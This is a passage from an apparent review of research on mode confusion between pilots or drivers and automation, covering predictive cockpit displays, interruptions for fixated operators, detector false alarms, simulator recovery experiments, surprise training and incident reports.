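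Byrnes and Sturton found 116 violations of four rules for predictable mode changes. They then simulated a confused driver, who corrected the mistake after a delay, in eight traffic scenarios. They judged 62 of the violations potentially dangerous because the confusion reduced the number of starting conditions from which the car avoided a crash. They didn't test real drivers, so their analysis shows where drivers could get confused, but not how often they do. A detector in the car could still give more weight to ambiguous behavior just after a mode change that breaks one of the rules.

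### Displays that show what comes next

A machine can help correct an operator's false belief without detecting it. If the display shows what the automation is about to do, the operator can compare that with what they expect.

*Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* provides evidence of what such a display would need to show. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe described surprising but correct automation behavior to airline pilots, asked for as many explanations as possible, and analyzed answers from 178 pilots. In the easiest case, an aircraft flew through the radio beam to the runway after a sharp turn, and 83 percent of the pilots who received it gave only acceptable explanations. A pilot flying by hand might overshoot the beam for the same reasons. The figure was 21 percent for a case in which vertical navigation failed to meet an altitude restriction. Pilots could explain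 that case only if they knew how the flight management computer uses its data, and the cockpit doesn't show most of those calculations.

Neither flying experience nor experience with automation predicted how well pilots did, so more flying hours will not necessarily close the remaining gaps. Mauro and colleagues conclude that training should teach pilots, for each mode, what the automation is controlling, which data it is using, which targets it is pursuing, and what it will do when it reaches them or fails to. The same list could specify what a display should show. On flight 1951, such a display would have shown that the autothrottle was controlling thrust using the left radio altimeter, that its target was idle power for touchdown, and that it would not return to speed control. The word "RETARD" conveyed only that the thrust levers were moving to idle.

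Cockpit screens already draw the planned path as a magenta line. NASA has tested a trajectory prediction system, described by Etherington, Kramer and colleagues in *Increasing Pilot's Understanding of Future Automation State*, that adds a green line for the path the aircraft will actually follow over the next five minutes if the pilots change nothing. A green circle marks each place where the automation will change mode, with the name of the new mode beside it. When a pilot turns a dial or extends the flaps, the prediction changes immediately.

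In the test flights, the plan was to descend quickly and slow to 250 knots shortly before a waypoint that the aircraft had to cross at 11,000 feet. The controller then asked the crew to slow down early. An airliner descends less steeply while it is slowing, so the aircraft rose above its planned path. The existing display projected the current angle and made it look as though the aircraft would be too high at the waypoint. But once the aircraft had slowed, it would descend more steeply than planned and return to the path in time. The green line let pilots see that the automation would meet the restriction unaided, whereas all the pilots flying without it extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that add drag. Not using the brakes saved about 500 pounds of fuel on that short stretch.

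Twenty airline pilots, in ten crews, rated the display above 6 on a 7-point scale of acceptability and reported no additional workload. They liked the display and felt better informed, but Etherington and colleagues did not measure whether it made mode confusion less frequent. When workload rose, many pilots quickly forgot about the display and went back to using the speed brakes. Etherington and colleagues expect training and daily use to help, but the result suggests that a predictive display may lose its effect during the busy periods when mode changes are easiest to miss.

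*Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (Mumaw, 2021) proposes an "interpreter" display with a similar purpose, a simple graphic that would show what the autoflight system is doing now and what it will do next. Mumaw writes that several earlier redesigns reduced pilots' confusion and errors but that the newest airliners have barely changed. He blames the cost of certification and training, and manufacturers' wish to let pilots move between related aircraft on the same license rating. The interpreter is therefore a separate screen that an airline could add to an existing cockpit. Mumaw describes initial evaluation work, which is far short of evidence from airline service. He also took part in a NASA simulator evaluation of two technologies for showing system state and flight path, which Etherington, Kramer and colleagues (2020) describe in *Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness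 technologies during transport operations*.

Current design guidance recommends displaying much the same information. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, December 2025) gives fourteen rules of thumb. One rule is that the display should always show which mode is active, how the machine works in that mode, what its goals are and under what conditions it will switch to another. The display should also give clear notice when the mode changes. Another rule is that users should be able to predict what the machine will do next, including how the machine itself may change.

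The invented car meets only a small part of this standard. Its symbol is always visible, but the change from green to grey is poor notice, and nothing tells the driver that the car will slow on a level road. Jalaeian and colleagues based the rules on 120 articles and revised them after two rounds of trials, in which eight and then thirteen practitioners judged whether the rules were usable. Jalaeian and colleagues acknowledge that the rules still need empirical evaluation in practice.

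### Interrupting a fixated operator

Some operators become so absorbed in one task that they miss other displays and even alarms. Researchers call this *attentional tunneling*. An ordinary alarm helps only after the operator disengages from the task. A *cognitive countermeasure* briefly removes what the operator is looking at and shows the important message in its place.

In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (2011), Dehais, Causse and Tremblay tested this on 23 people who operated a real ground robot through a screen. The robot drove itself to a search area, and the participant then took control to read a message on each side of a target. Partway through this task, the experimenter triggered a low-battery event, which made the robot switch to its supervised mode and start driving back to base. The battery icon turned orange with a message below it, the mode label flashed twice, and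 the mission label changed to "Back to base". All the participants had learned what these signs meant and practiced letting the robot return.

In the control group, eight of the twelve people kept trying to read the target. The robot's behavior surprised them, but they said afterwards that they had noticed none of the changes on the screen. The other eleven participants experienced the same failure, but with a countermeasure. Their video disappeared for one second, an explanation of the robot's behavior replaced it for three seconds, and the video then returned with the explanation on top for three more. The robot stood still in the meantime. All eleven noticed the failure and understood what the robot was doing, and ten let it go home. The eleventh chose to continue, thinking enough power remained. Ten of eleven people let the robot return with the countermeasure, compared with four of twelve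 without it (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.009).

The effect is large, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the countermeasure produced it. The second group also saw a plain explanation in the middle of their field of view, and the robot stayed still for several seconds. A third group that saw the explanation over an uninterrupted video would have shown whether hiding the video was necessary. All the participants were defense staff on one short mission, so the result may not apply to experienced operators who have seen the interruption many times.

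The system also did not detect whether anyone was fixated. It interrupted every participant in the second group at the moment of failure. Some of them probably didn't need the interruption, since four people in the control group noticed the low battery without help. An unnecessary interruption did little harm there because the robot could stop. It could do more harm to a pilot on final approach, who can't stop the aircraft and may have good reason to stare at the speed or the runway.

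Airbus sponsored research on fixated pilots in its Ghost project, and *The perseveration syndrome in the pilot's activity* presents two preliminary experiments. *Red Alert* (Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais, 2020) tested a gentler design on 22 air traffic controllers. The design leaves all the information in place and turns the whole screen a transparent orange-red for 0.3 seconds. Nobody told the controllers in advance what the flash meant. The flash shortened their reactions and improved detection, and the half who worked out its purpose by themselves detected 91.7 percent of the events. That figure measures how often people noticed an event after a prompt, not how often a machine recognized a fixated person. The controllers who understood the flash may also have been more alert to begin with, since they were not assigned to that group.

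### When the detector is wrong

Because serious mismatches are rare, most alarms from a detector that reports on an operator's belief may be false, even if the detector is fairly accurate. In an invented example, a pilot is badly confused about the mode on 10 of 1,000 flights. A detector catches 9 of the 10 cases and gives a false alarm on 5 percent of the other 990 flights, or about 50. Only 9 of its 59 alarms, or about 15 percent, are correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5 percent would raise that share to about 64 percent. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how common the confusion is.

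Besides distracting pilots, false alarms can teach them to ignore the warning even when it is correct. A pilot who trusts a false alarm may also abandon a correct belief, creating the kind of mismatch the detector was built to find.

The risk is greater if the machine also changes its behavior based on its estimate. Smith and colleagues suggest that an assistant could hand tasks back to people as their awareness declines, to keep them involved, but take tasks over if awareness falls critically low. Near that threshold, a small error in the estimate makes the assistant do the opposite of what it should. A person who is already overwhelmed could receive more work, and one who is coping could lose a task they wanted to keep. Such mistakes would be common, because the prediction errors are only 20 percent smaller than those from guessing the average.

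Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that a machine be no more assertive than necessary, because a misleading intervention does more harm when it is forceful. Their scale runs from displaying information neutrally, through highlighting it and making recommendations, to interrupting the user, stopping the work and taking over. They count any technology that makes an inference as at least moderately assertive. A countermeasure that blanks the screen belongs near the upper end, and is hard to justify unless the danger is immediate and the operator has not responded to milder measures.

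The wording of the message also affects how much a detector's mistake matters. If the detector is wrong about what a driver believes, the message "you seem to think the cruise control is on" is false, but "cruise control is on standby" is still true, and reading it takes a driver who already knew only a second. A modestly accurate detector could therefore be used to time when the mode is highlighted, as long as the message itself is based on the machine's actual state. For an operator who sees the mode but misunderstands it, the message would also have to state the consequence. The nine pilots who had already looked at "VNAV ALT" would have gained little from a brighter label, but "will not descend at the planned point" would have told them what they were missing.

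## Recovery in simulator experiments

A pilot who notices a mismatch still has to return the aircraft to a safe condition, often before finding out what went wrong. In a simulator, researchers can create the same mismatch for every pilot, time the reactions and ask afterwards what each pilot understood. They also have to define recovery, which might mean staying within a height limit, landing, or following an ideal series of steps. A flight that meets one of these definitions may fail another.

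### Predicting conflicts with tokens

Pizziol and colleagues predicted three conflicts between pilot and autopilot before they tested anyone. Their model is a *Petri net*, a diagram made of *places* and *transitions*. Each place stands for a state, such as "climbing", and a token in that place means the state holds now. A transition stands for an event and can fire only when every place leading into it contains a token. Firing removes those tokens and adds new ones to the places that follow.

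One token marks the autopilot's actual state, and another marks the state the pilot assumes. Suppose both start in state S1. If the pilot presses a button to change the mode, both tokens move to S2:

(autopilot S1, pilot S1) → (autopilot S2, pilot S2).

If the autopilot changes the mode by itself and the pilot doesn't notice, only the autopilot's token moves:

(autopilot S1, pilot S1) → (autopilot S2, pilot S1).

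The button's transition needs both tokens in S1, but only the pilot's token is there now, so it can't fire. Modelers call such a transition *dead*. The real button may still work, but a dead transition marks a point where the pilot and the autopilot have stopped changing state together. An analyst can search the net for dead transitions without listing every false belief a pilot might hold. Pizziol and colleagues do not guarantee that the search finds every conflict.

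They applied the method to an autopilot of their own design, which combined features of several real ones, and it identified three hidden transitions:

- *Unwanted climb*: The aircraft is level and close to its maximum speed. To prevent an overspeed, the autopilot starts to climb at 1,000 feet per minute.
- *Lost autopilot*: Strong winds push the aircraft past its maximum speed, and the autopilot disconnects. The overspeed alarm suppresses the alarm for the disconnection.
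- *Refused descent*: The aircraft comes close to its maximum speed while descending. The overspeed rule calls for a climb, but the pilot has selected a lower altitude. Another rule resolves such contradictions by leveling off, so the aircraft stops descending.

### Ten pilots and three conflicts

Ten general aviation pilots, with 55 to 12,000 flying hours, then flew a 15-minute scenario that contained all three conflicts. The experimenters had told them to expect abnormal situations, taught them the autopilot's rules and made them repeat the rules from memory. In an hour of simulator training, the pilots had also practiced recovering from an automatic climb, a disconnection, and a selected altitude that contradicted the vertical speed.

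| Conflict | Limit for recovery | Time to reach the limit if the pilot does nothing | Faced it | Detected it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted climb | 100 feet above the assigned altitude | About 6 s | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Lost autopilot | 500 feet from the assigned altitude | About 32 s | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Refused descent | 500 feet from the intended descent path | About 30 s | 9 | 8 | 1 |

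The times are rough estimates from the rates of climb and descent. At 1,000 feet per minute, for example, an aircraft gains 100 feet in 6 seconds. An aircraft needs a moment to change its vertical speed, so the pilots had slightly longer than these estimates. The one pilot who recovered from the unwanted climb first acted after 9 seconds.

The unwanted climb came just after takeoff, when a controller told the pilots to level off at once because of another aircraft 600 feet above them. Eight of the nine who faced it climbed too far. All eight said afterwards that they had noticed neither the mode change nor the extra height because they were busy entering the controller's instructions. The short time limit made recovery difficult but does not explain why these pilots never noticed the climb. The tenth pilot anticipated the problem and slowed the aircraft, so the autopilot did not climb.

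The autopilot disengaged during a quieter part of the flight, 300 feet below the altitude where the aircraft should have leveled off. The pilots were watching the altimeter and saw it keep rising. To recover, they only had to press the autopilot button again. They took 3 to 37 seconds to make their first relevant action. Two of the three pilots who failed to recover had acted after 6 and 9 seconds, sooner than five of the seven who succeeded. Ranking the pilots only by the time to their first correct action would have placed those two among the best.

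In the refused descent, most pilots noticed that something was wrong but didn't know what to do. Of the eight who noticed, only three took a relevant action, after 25, 27 and 40 seconds, and only the fastest recovered. One pilot said afterwards that he had understood the autopilot's behavior, while the others thought it had failed. Pizziol and colleagues do not say whether he was the one who recovered.

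The training had covered both rules behind the refused descent, but in this flight the two rules acted together. Pizziol and colleagues suggest displaying an explanation, such as "Level-off because speed is excessive and vertical speed is inconsistent". Their model could not have predicted the pilots' misunderstanding because it covers only missed changes. They have since worked on a version that adds a third state for the pilot's token, representing a change that the pilot notices but misinterprets.

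According to the abstract, eight pilots failed to notice the unwanted climb, but the results table lists seven. The eight come from interviews after the flight, whereas the table counts a pilot as detecting a conflict if he or she made a remark or took a relevant action during the flight. One pilot evidently reacted in flight but later reported noticing nothing. The abstract also states that every pilot detected the refused descent, but the table lists one who faced it and showed no sign of detecting it. That pilot may have mentioned it only in the interview.

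Eight pilots faced all three conflicts. One recovered from the unwanted climb, five from the lost autopilot and one from the refused descent. Differences this large would be unusual if the conflicts were equally difficult (Cochran's Q = 6.4, p ≈ 0.04). But every pilot met the conflicts in the same order and at the same workload, so the experiment cannot separate a conflict's difficulty from its timing. The small sample also makes estimates of recovery rates imprecise. If seven of ten pilots recover, the true rate among similar pilots could plausibly be from 35 to 93 percent.

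The experiment is a weak test of the Petri net's predictions. Pizziol and colleagues counted a prediction as confirmed if some pilots failed to resolve the conflict. They left out automatic changes that the model classed as harmless, so the experiment doesn't show whether pilots would have handled those any better. It is more useful as evidence about the pilots, who missed one conflict almost entirely and misunderstood another even though they had practiced each rule within the previous hour or so.

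### Correcting the flight path without a diagnosis

Airline pilots also tend to recover without finding the cause. Nikolic and Sarter (2007), in *Flight Deck Disturbance Management*, studied twelve of them in a one-hour simulator flight. The other pilot was a *confederate*, someone working for the experimenters. The scenario contained three difficult tasks and events likely to make pilots act wrongly or misjudge what the automation was doing. For each one, they compared the pilot's behavior with a *canonical path*, an ideal way to handle it. Afterwards, they questioned the pilots about the system.

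The pilots seldom followed the ideal path. They often detected disturbances late and rarely tried to diagnose them, partly because they lacked the necessary knowledge and partly because they had little time. In many cases they used a generic recovery that worked but was inefficient. *Beyond Automation Surprises* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2005), which appears to be an earlier report of the same study, identifies the aircraft as a Boeing 747-400 and adds that poor feedback delayed detection, giving the disturbances time to worsen. Even so, the pilots completed the flight successfully overall.

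A generic recovery can leave the cause of a surprise in place. Suppose the flight management system levels the aircraft off too early because of an altitude restriction the pilot has forgotten. The pilot could find the restriction and delete it, or could dial in a rate of descent, which gets the aircraft down without the pilot needing to know why it leveled off. In terms of the four points of divergence, a pilot who takes the second option has recovered without re-converging. The restriction is still in the computer and may cause another surprise when the pilot returns to the original mode.

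Nikolic and Sarter also found that pilots relied on high levels of automation to deal with the consequences of an error. By contrast, the airline training managers whom Woods and Sarter interviewed thought the most important lesson was when to click the automation off. Automation can reduce a pilot's workload during a recovery, which may be a good reason to keep it on, but relying on it is risky when the pilot has just misjudged the system.

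In the refused descent, pilots showed a similar reluctance to give up on the automation. Disconnecting the autopilot and descending by hand should have worked whatever the cause, provided they did it early enough. The pilots who thought the autopilot had failed had an obvious reason to try this, but most of them did not recover in time. Pizziol and colleagues quote Woods and Sarter's description of crews who persist with a problem in the automation instead of switching to a more direct way to control the flight path.

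Nikolic and Sarter chose events that were likely to cause trouble, so their study doesn't show how often pilots need to recover on ordinary flights. The confederate may also have made detection harder than it would be in a real crew, where a colleague is free to point out a mistake. They tested the pilots' knowledge of the system in the debriefing, so their finding about gaps in knowledge is better supported than if they had inferred it from behavior alone.

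### A fuel leak behind a computer fault

A pilot can correct an altitude without knowing why it was wrong, but some faults keep doing damage until the crew find them. In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014) tested how crews recover from this kind of fault, using the Airbus A330's fuel system, which is normally almost fully automatic. Ten two-pilot crews took part without knowing what the study was about. All of the pilots flew the A330 in their jobs at the time.

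The crews were crossing the Atlantic toward the Caribbean, far from any airport. One of the two fuel computers was out of service from the start, which the rules allow. During the flight, they lost automatic fuel management altogether. This failure obscured a more serious one, a leak of 1.5 kilograms of fuel per second. A crew who spent ten minutes trying to repair the computer would lose 900 kilograms.

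The researchers measured recovery by how much fuel each crew would have had left on landing.

| Measure | Best crew | Worst crew |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel left on landing | 4,470 kg | −500 kg |
| Share of the fuel at risk that leaked away | 41% | 94% |
| Extra distance flown, compared with the shortest diversion | 6% | 49% |
| Fuel burned per nautical mile | 7.6 kg | 13.7 kg |

Each row ranks the crews separately, so the best crew in one row may not be the best in another. The negative figure means one crew's plan would have emptied the tanks before landing. Two others would have landed with about 400 and 500 kilograms of fuel, enough for perhaps another 30 to 70 nautical miles at the rates in the table. The other seven would have had more than 2,500 kilograms left.

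These figures are projections. Each session ended once the crew had run out of ideas for diagnosing the fault and had announced where they would land, and Mohrmann and colleagues calculated the remaining hour or more of flight from the crew's stated plans. A real crew would have kept watching the fuel gauges and might have changed a bad plan, so the figures are a better measure of the quality of decisions made during the session than of who would have reached an airport.

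The crews could partly recover without understanding the fault. From a certain point in the scenario, they had enough information to decide to divert. Turning early toward the nearest suitable airport reduced the distance they had to fly. To save the fuel still at risk, they also had to work out what was happening in a complicated system of tanks and pipes.

Some crews assumed that the computer was at fault and reset it repeatedly, or waited for another warning. Others followed checklists, expecting them to solve the problem. This often made the leak harder to understand, because each checklist changed the aircraft's configuration. The few crews who knew more about fuel systems in general chose and applied the checklists better. Pilots who cross-checked each other's actions also did better.

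Mohrmann and colleagues conclude that poor awareness of the automation directly led to worse decisions, but their method cannot establish this. They ranked the ten crews by performance, compared each crew's behavior with that of the next crew in the ranking, and treated the differences as the cause of the better result. Neighboring crews differ in many ways at once, and any of these could have mattered. The researchers did guard against one bias by sorting their observations before they saw the performance figures. Technical knowledge plausibly helped, since the leak was hard to isolate without it, but measuring how much it helped would require an experiment that varied that knowledge. The pilots' answers to a questionnaire about their attitude to automation were not significantly related to performance.

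### Man4Gen and what happens after the first recovery

The fuel study ran alongside Man4Gen, an EU-funded project on pilots who suddenly have to stop monitoring reliable systems and take control. The *Final Report Summary*, published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes simulator experiments on how pilots become confused when using automation.

In one experiment, twelve airline crews approached an airport in a simulated Boeing 747-400 and had to go around because of wind and poor visibility. A controller then gave each crew a new heading. *Startle Update* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that when the pilot dialed it in, neither the control panel nor the flight display changed. The autopilot's heading function had failed without an alert.

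The crews coped with this well. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) reports that three crews had already switched the autopilot off and that the others discovered the failure relatively quickly. They were probably quicker than the pilots in the unwanted climb because they had just commanded a turn and were waiting for it. Whatever the cause, they could also solve the problem by switching off the autopilot and turning by hand.

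That remedy left crews with less attention to spare for the engines, because they had to fly by hand. Birds struck the aircraft during the climb, stopping one engine and damaging two others. Two of the crews whose flights Woltjer and colleagues examined in detail never reconsidered using the autopilot after the heading failure. A third crew, who had already switched the autopilot off and so had not experienced the failure, later switched it back on to reduce their workload. It is hard to say who was right, since the crews who had seen the autopilot fail had good reason to distrust it.

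Diagnosis mattered more for the engines. The two damaged engines *surged*, meaning the airflow through them repeatedly broke down, and they made a strange noise until the crew reduced their thrust. Rosenkrans reports that 67 percent of the 747 crews used the procedure for a flameout or stall of several engines, although their training called for the engine surge procedure. All the crews landed, though more than half returned to the same runway, where the wind had shifted to a tailwind.

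Industry experts scored each crew on a list of desirable actions, and the scores varied far more than the outcomes did. Woltjer and colleagues examined nine crews from the lower and upper parts of the score range. The table shows five of them.

| Crew | How they managed the engines | How they flew the second approach | Expert score, engines | Expert score, approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Alternated between evaluating and acting, then reviewed the result | Checked the situation twice and followed their decisions through | 71% | 75% |
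| 10 | Identified the problem, acted and evaluated | Took time to run procedures and assess the risks | 57% | 75% |
| 11 | Discussed and acted without coordinating the two | Gained time and began to plan further ahead | 29% | 75% |
| 4 | Set priorities, but a short turn left too little time | Hardly discussed the approach and aimed to land | 43% | 0% |
| 12 | Acted at once with little evaluation | Acted without evaluating first | 14% | 13% |

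Crew 4 carried out none of the eight desirable actions for the approach but still landed the aircraft. Counting only landings would have given crews 4 and 6 the same score. Crew 11 did poorly with the engines but well afterwards, so a bad start did not determine performance for the rest of the flight. Crews 10 and 12 both dealt with the heading failure by disconnecting the autopilot, but their later scores were very different.

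Woltjer and colleagues also classified each crew's level of control, from *scrambled*, where actions are practically random, through *opportunistic* and *tactical* to *strategic*, where the crew act on predictions. Crews with more control generally had higher expert scores. They tended to create time for themselves, whereas crew 12 turned back toward the runway early and left itself short of time. The agreement between the two measures is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose crews from both ends of the expert scores, which makes a relationship look stronger, and because crews score higher on both measures if they evaluate the situation and plan ahead.

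The second experiment used an invented fault that appears in no manual, so no crew could have recognized it from training. After lightning struck the crews' simulated A330, the autothrust (Airbus's name for the autothrottle) worked in modes that need constant thrust but dropped out whenever it had to hold a speed. The crews also had an overheating engine, and a storm was approaching Amsterdam, the airport they had just left. They had to decide where to land before they could be sure what the autothrust would do.

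The crews whom the experts rated higher on anticipation all landed at Brussels, where the weather was better. The lower-rated crews chose Amsterdam, although one of them diverted to Brussels after two failed attempts. In the first five minutes after the decision to cancel the flight, immediate actions made up 48 percent of the Amsterdam crews' recorded activity and 24 percent of the Brussels crews'. Woltjer and colleagues conclude that some of the Amsterdam crews got stuck on short-term problems, such as the engines, and considered their landing options too late, while others decided quickly on too little information. The choice of airport may also explain the difference in activity, because a crew that has already chosen the nearest airport has to start preparing the aircraft sooner. Landing at Amsterdam was not simply a mistake, since the airport also had practical advantages.

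### When recovery requires understanding

The answer to whether operators have to understand a mismatch in order to recover depends heavily on what a study counts as recovery.

| Study | What counted as recovery | Did the operator need to understand the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Pizziol and colleagues | Staying within a height limit | No for the lost autopilot, where the altimeter was enough. Probably not for the refused descent either, but most pilots found no other way out |
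| Nikolic and Sarter | Handling the event close to an ideal path | No to complete the flight, but usually yes to do it efficiently |
| Mohrmann and colleagues | Fuel left on landing | No to divert early, but yes to limit the leak |
| Woltjer and colleagues, heading failure | Turning to the new heading by hand | No |
| Woltjer and colleagues, engine damage | A list of actions chosen by experts | Yes to choose the right procedure, but no to land |

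An operator doesn't need to know what caused a failure if one action works for every likely cause and there is still time to take it, as after the heading failure. The choice was harder when the engines surged, because the correct procedure depended on which fault the crew had. Knowing the cause also matters more the longer a flight continues after the first recovery, because an unexplained fuel loss or a forgotten entry in the flight computer can cause trouble again an hour later. Most experiments end before that could happen.

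None of these studies measured re-convergence precisely. Researchers inferred it from remarks in the cockpit or asked about it afterwards, when the pilots had had time to work out what must have happened. A stronger test would be to pause the simulation just after the recovery and ask the pilot which mode is active and what the aircraft will do next. Pausing could affect the rest of the flight, but the answers would distinguish a pilot who understood the problem from one who found an action that happened to work.

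Larger samples are easier to obtain outside the cockpit. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* placed 204 university students in an air traffic control simulation, half with a lower degree of automation and half with a higher one. Groups of that size can reveal much smaller differences than groups of ten. However, students lack a controller's experience, and a person who has to take over manual work was not necessarily wrong about what the automation was doing.

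### Silent failures in a driving simulator

In many driving experiments, drivers receive an alert to take over, which tests how quickly they respond to a change they have been told about. A *silent failure*, in which the automation stops steering without warning, is closer to mode confusion because the driver believes the car is still steering itself until she notices the change.

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, an experiment from 2020, classified each failure by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. For a car that drifts sideways at a steady speed, this time is

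time available = distance to the edge / sideways speed.

A car one meter from the edge of the road leaves it after 4 seconds if it drifts at 0.25 meters per second, and after 1 second if it drifts at 1 meter per second. The driver recovers only if she notices the drift and starts to steer, and the car responds, within that time. As in the heading failure, she doesn't have to know why the steering stopped, because turning the wheel works whatever the cause.

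The researchers tested failures of widely varying severity, both in good conditions and while drivers had an extra mental task. They then fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between drivers and for variation in the same driver from one failure to the next, and used it to simulate the outcomes of hypothetical failures on real roads. This variation matters because even when the average reaction is fast enough, some reactions can be so slow that the car leaves the road.

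To measure that variation, the researchers had to expose drivers to many failures. Varying the severity made it harder for drivers to learn one fixed response, but people who have already seen the steering fail several times expect it to fail again. A driver who has relied on the system for months without a problem may take much longer to notice a failure. The experiment also doesn't cover drivers who mistake an assisted mode for an automated one. Their car may be working as designed, so they may see no drift to correct until it encounters something it cannot handle.

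### Training for surprise

Pilots may get little practice with subtle failures of this sort. Sunjoo Advani, an aerospace engineer who worked on Man4Gen, said in a conference talk quoted by Rosenkrans that training simulators usually have the automation either on or off, with no slight failures programmed in. Woltjer and colleagues cite earlier research in which pilots had difficulty with abnormal events that were unexpected and took a different form than in routine training.

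In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman, van Oorschot and van Paassen (2018) tested whether less predictable practice helps pilots handle surprises. One group of ten pilots had unpredictable and varied practice with aircraft control problems, while the comparison group knew which problems were coming. The simulated aircraft was largely unfamiliar to the participants, so that they could not rely on habits from the type they usually flew. Landman told Inside Science that the group with more unpredictable and varied training performed better in a surprising test scenario. Having to work out each problem for themselves may have given these pilots practice in replacing a wrong explanation, which is the essential skill according to the reframing account of surprise.

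The benefit may not extend to every kind of surprise. *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, also from Delft, describes a very similar experiment with 21 airline pilots in two groups, each given half an hour of flying practice. The pilots with unpredictable training did better in a surprise scenario related to their training, but not in an unrelated one. The two accounts are so similar that they may describe overlapping work, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

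Groups this small can miss a useful effect. With ten or eleven pilots in each, a standard statistical test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the groups differ by about 1.3 standard deviations, which is a very large effect for half an hour of training. The result from the unrelated scenario therefore doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, but it is evidence against the idea that a short course can make pilots much better at handling any surprise.

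*Startle Effect Management* (Field, Boland and colleagues, 2018), a study for the European Aviation Safety Agency, tested training in a technique for managing pilots' immediate startle reactions. A classroom session combined with simulator coaching worked better than the classroom session alone. The pilots rated the training highly and felt confident that they could use the technique. But even a calm pilot could not have explained the refused descent without knowing how two of the autopilot's rules worked together.

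## Recovery in incidents and accidents

Much of what researchers know about recovery outside the simulator, where no experimenter introduces the fault or times the recovery, comes from the crews' own accounts. Many US pilots send these to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a voluntary reporting program run by NASA. In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) searched ASRS reports from airline crews in 2012. They retrieved 558 that mentioned automation and found that in 234 of them the automation had done something the pilots did not expect.

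In 64 percent of these 234 cases, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. The most common problem was an unexpected vertical path (48 cases), followed by deviations in course (35), altitude (33) and airspeed (27). In another 21 cases, the crew noticed unexpected changes in control before the aircraft had moved far from its intended path. Only ten reports concerned an unexpected mode change itself. As in the events that Woods and Sarter studied, crews mostly learned of a mismatch from the aircraft's behavior rather than from the mode display.

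Pilots were the first to notice in 78 percent of cases. Air traffic controllers noticed at the same time or earlier in 20 percent of cases overall, but in 69 percent of course deviations and 36 percent of altitude deviations. Controllers can see on their screens when an aircraft leaves its route, but only the pilots can see the descent path calculated by the flight computer. The Dutch pilot survey recorded no detections by controllers and probably missed such cases. The controllers' share in the ASRS data may be too high, because US pilots can gain some protection from penalties by reporting an unintentional violation, which gives them a reason to report deviations that a controller has seen.

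### Where the surprises came from

Trippe and Mauro could identify what set off the surprise in 213 cases. Pilots' own actions triggered 66 percent of these surprises, and the automation or another technical system triggered 24 percent. In all eleven cases of known origin where a waypoint disappeared from the route, a pilot's action had caused it, although pilots often complain that the flight computer "drops" waypoints. A technical system, however, was responsible for 80 percent of autopilot disconnections.

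Pilots in the Dutch survey blamed malfunctions far more often. The two studies cover different events, but the contrast somewhat supports de Boer and Dekker's suspicion that pilots may describe automation as broken when they don't understand it. The ASRS reports cannot show whether this is true, because pilots often mentioned contacting maintenance but rarely reported what the engineers found.

In just over half of the cases that began with a pilot's action (73 of 140), the crew were trying to comply with an instruction from air traffic control. Typically, they received a route change, entered it incorrectly in the flight computer, and noticed only when the aircraft turned the wrong way. Fifty-five percent of all surprises came during arrival and approach, when controllers often change instructions and errors made earlier in the flight may first take effect. Trippe and Mauro therefore recommend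 simpler arrival procedures with fewer late changes, better training, and displays that predict the flight path.

### Taking manual control or keeping the automation

Trippe and Mauro could compare the level of automation before and after the surprise in 200 cases. The pilots took manual control in 90 of these (45 percent) and used automation to recover in the other 110 (55 percent). Ninety-five of the 200 crews (48 percent) stayed at the same level of automation throughout.

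The choice varied with the mode in use. Lateral navigation follows the programmed route across the ground, and vertical navigation follows the programmed climb or descent.

| Mode at the time of the surprise | Cases | Stayed in that mode | Changed to the mode control panel | Took manual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical navigation | 72 | 32% | 22% | 42% |
| Lateral navigation | 36 | 56% | 14% | 22% |
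| Mode control panel | 28 | 64% | – | 32% |

Trippe and Mauro conclude that pilots need not return to manual control to recover. The reports support that conclusion, since many crews recovered with the automation on. The reports do not show whether manual control or automation works better, because crews chose according to the situation. A pilot with plenty of time may correct a route in the computer, while one who is about to pass through an assigned altitude may have to push or pull on the controls immediately. In eleven cases the autopilot had disconnected, so the crew had manual control without choosing it. Other crews had good reason to keep the automation on, because some modern arrival procedures may be too complex to fly reliably by hand.

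Even with a record of every success and failure, a simple comparison could give the wrong answer if, for example, crews flew by hand more often after severe surprises.

| Type of surprise | Recovered by hand | Recovered with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 of 20 (100%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Severe | 56 of 80 (70%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All | 76 of 100 (76%) | 86 of 100 (86%) |

Manual control works better than automation for both mild and severe surprises, but automation looks better in the totals because crews used it mainly for the easy cases. A fair comparison would have to match surprises by severity and time available.

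The ASRS reports also contain too few failures for such a comparison, because pilots who file them have survived, usually with an undamaged aircraft. In some cases the controller gave the crew a new clearance, so they did not have to return to their original path. This depended on having enough empty sky around the aircraft.

### Understanding too late

At the other extreme, Silva and Hansman studied eleven accidents. Eight involved confusion about the autothrottle. The other three involved different automatic systems and ended in *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a crew flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. Silva and Hansman found divergence in all eleven, as expected, because they chose accidents that involved mode confusion. For the same reason, eight out of eleven is not an estimate of how often the autothrottle is to blame.

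For the autothrottle cases, they drew a timeline of divergence, re-convergence, recovery and impact, which van den Eijkel reproduces. Such a timeline separates a crew who understand too late from a crew who never understand. The deadline for understanding comes some time before the impact:

latest useful moment = time of impact − time to act − time for the aircraft to respond.

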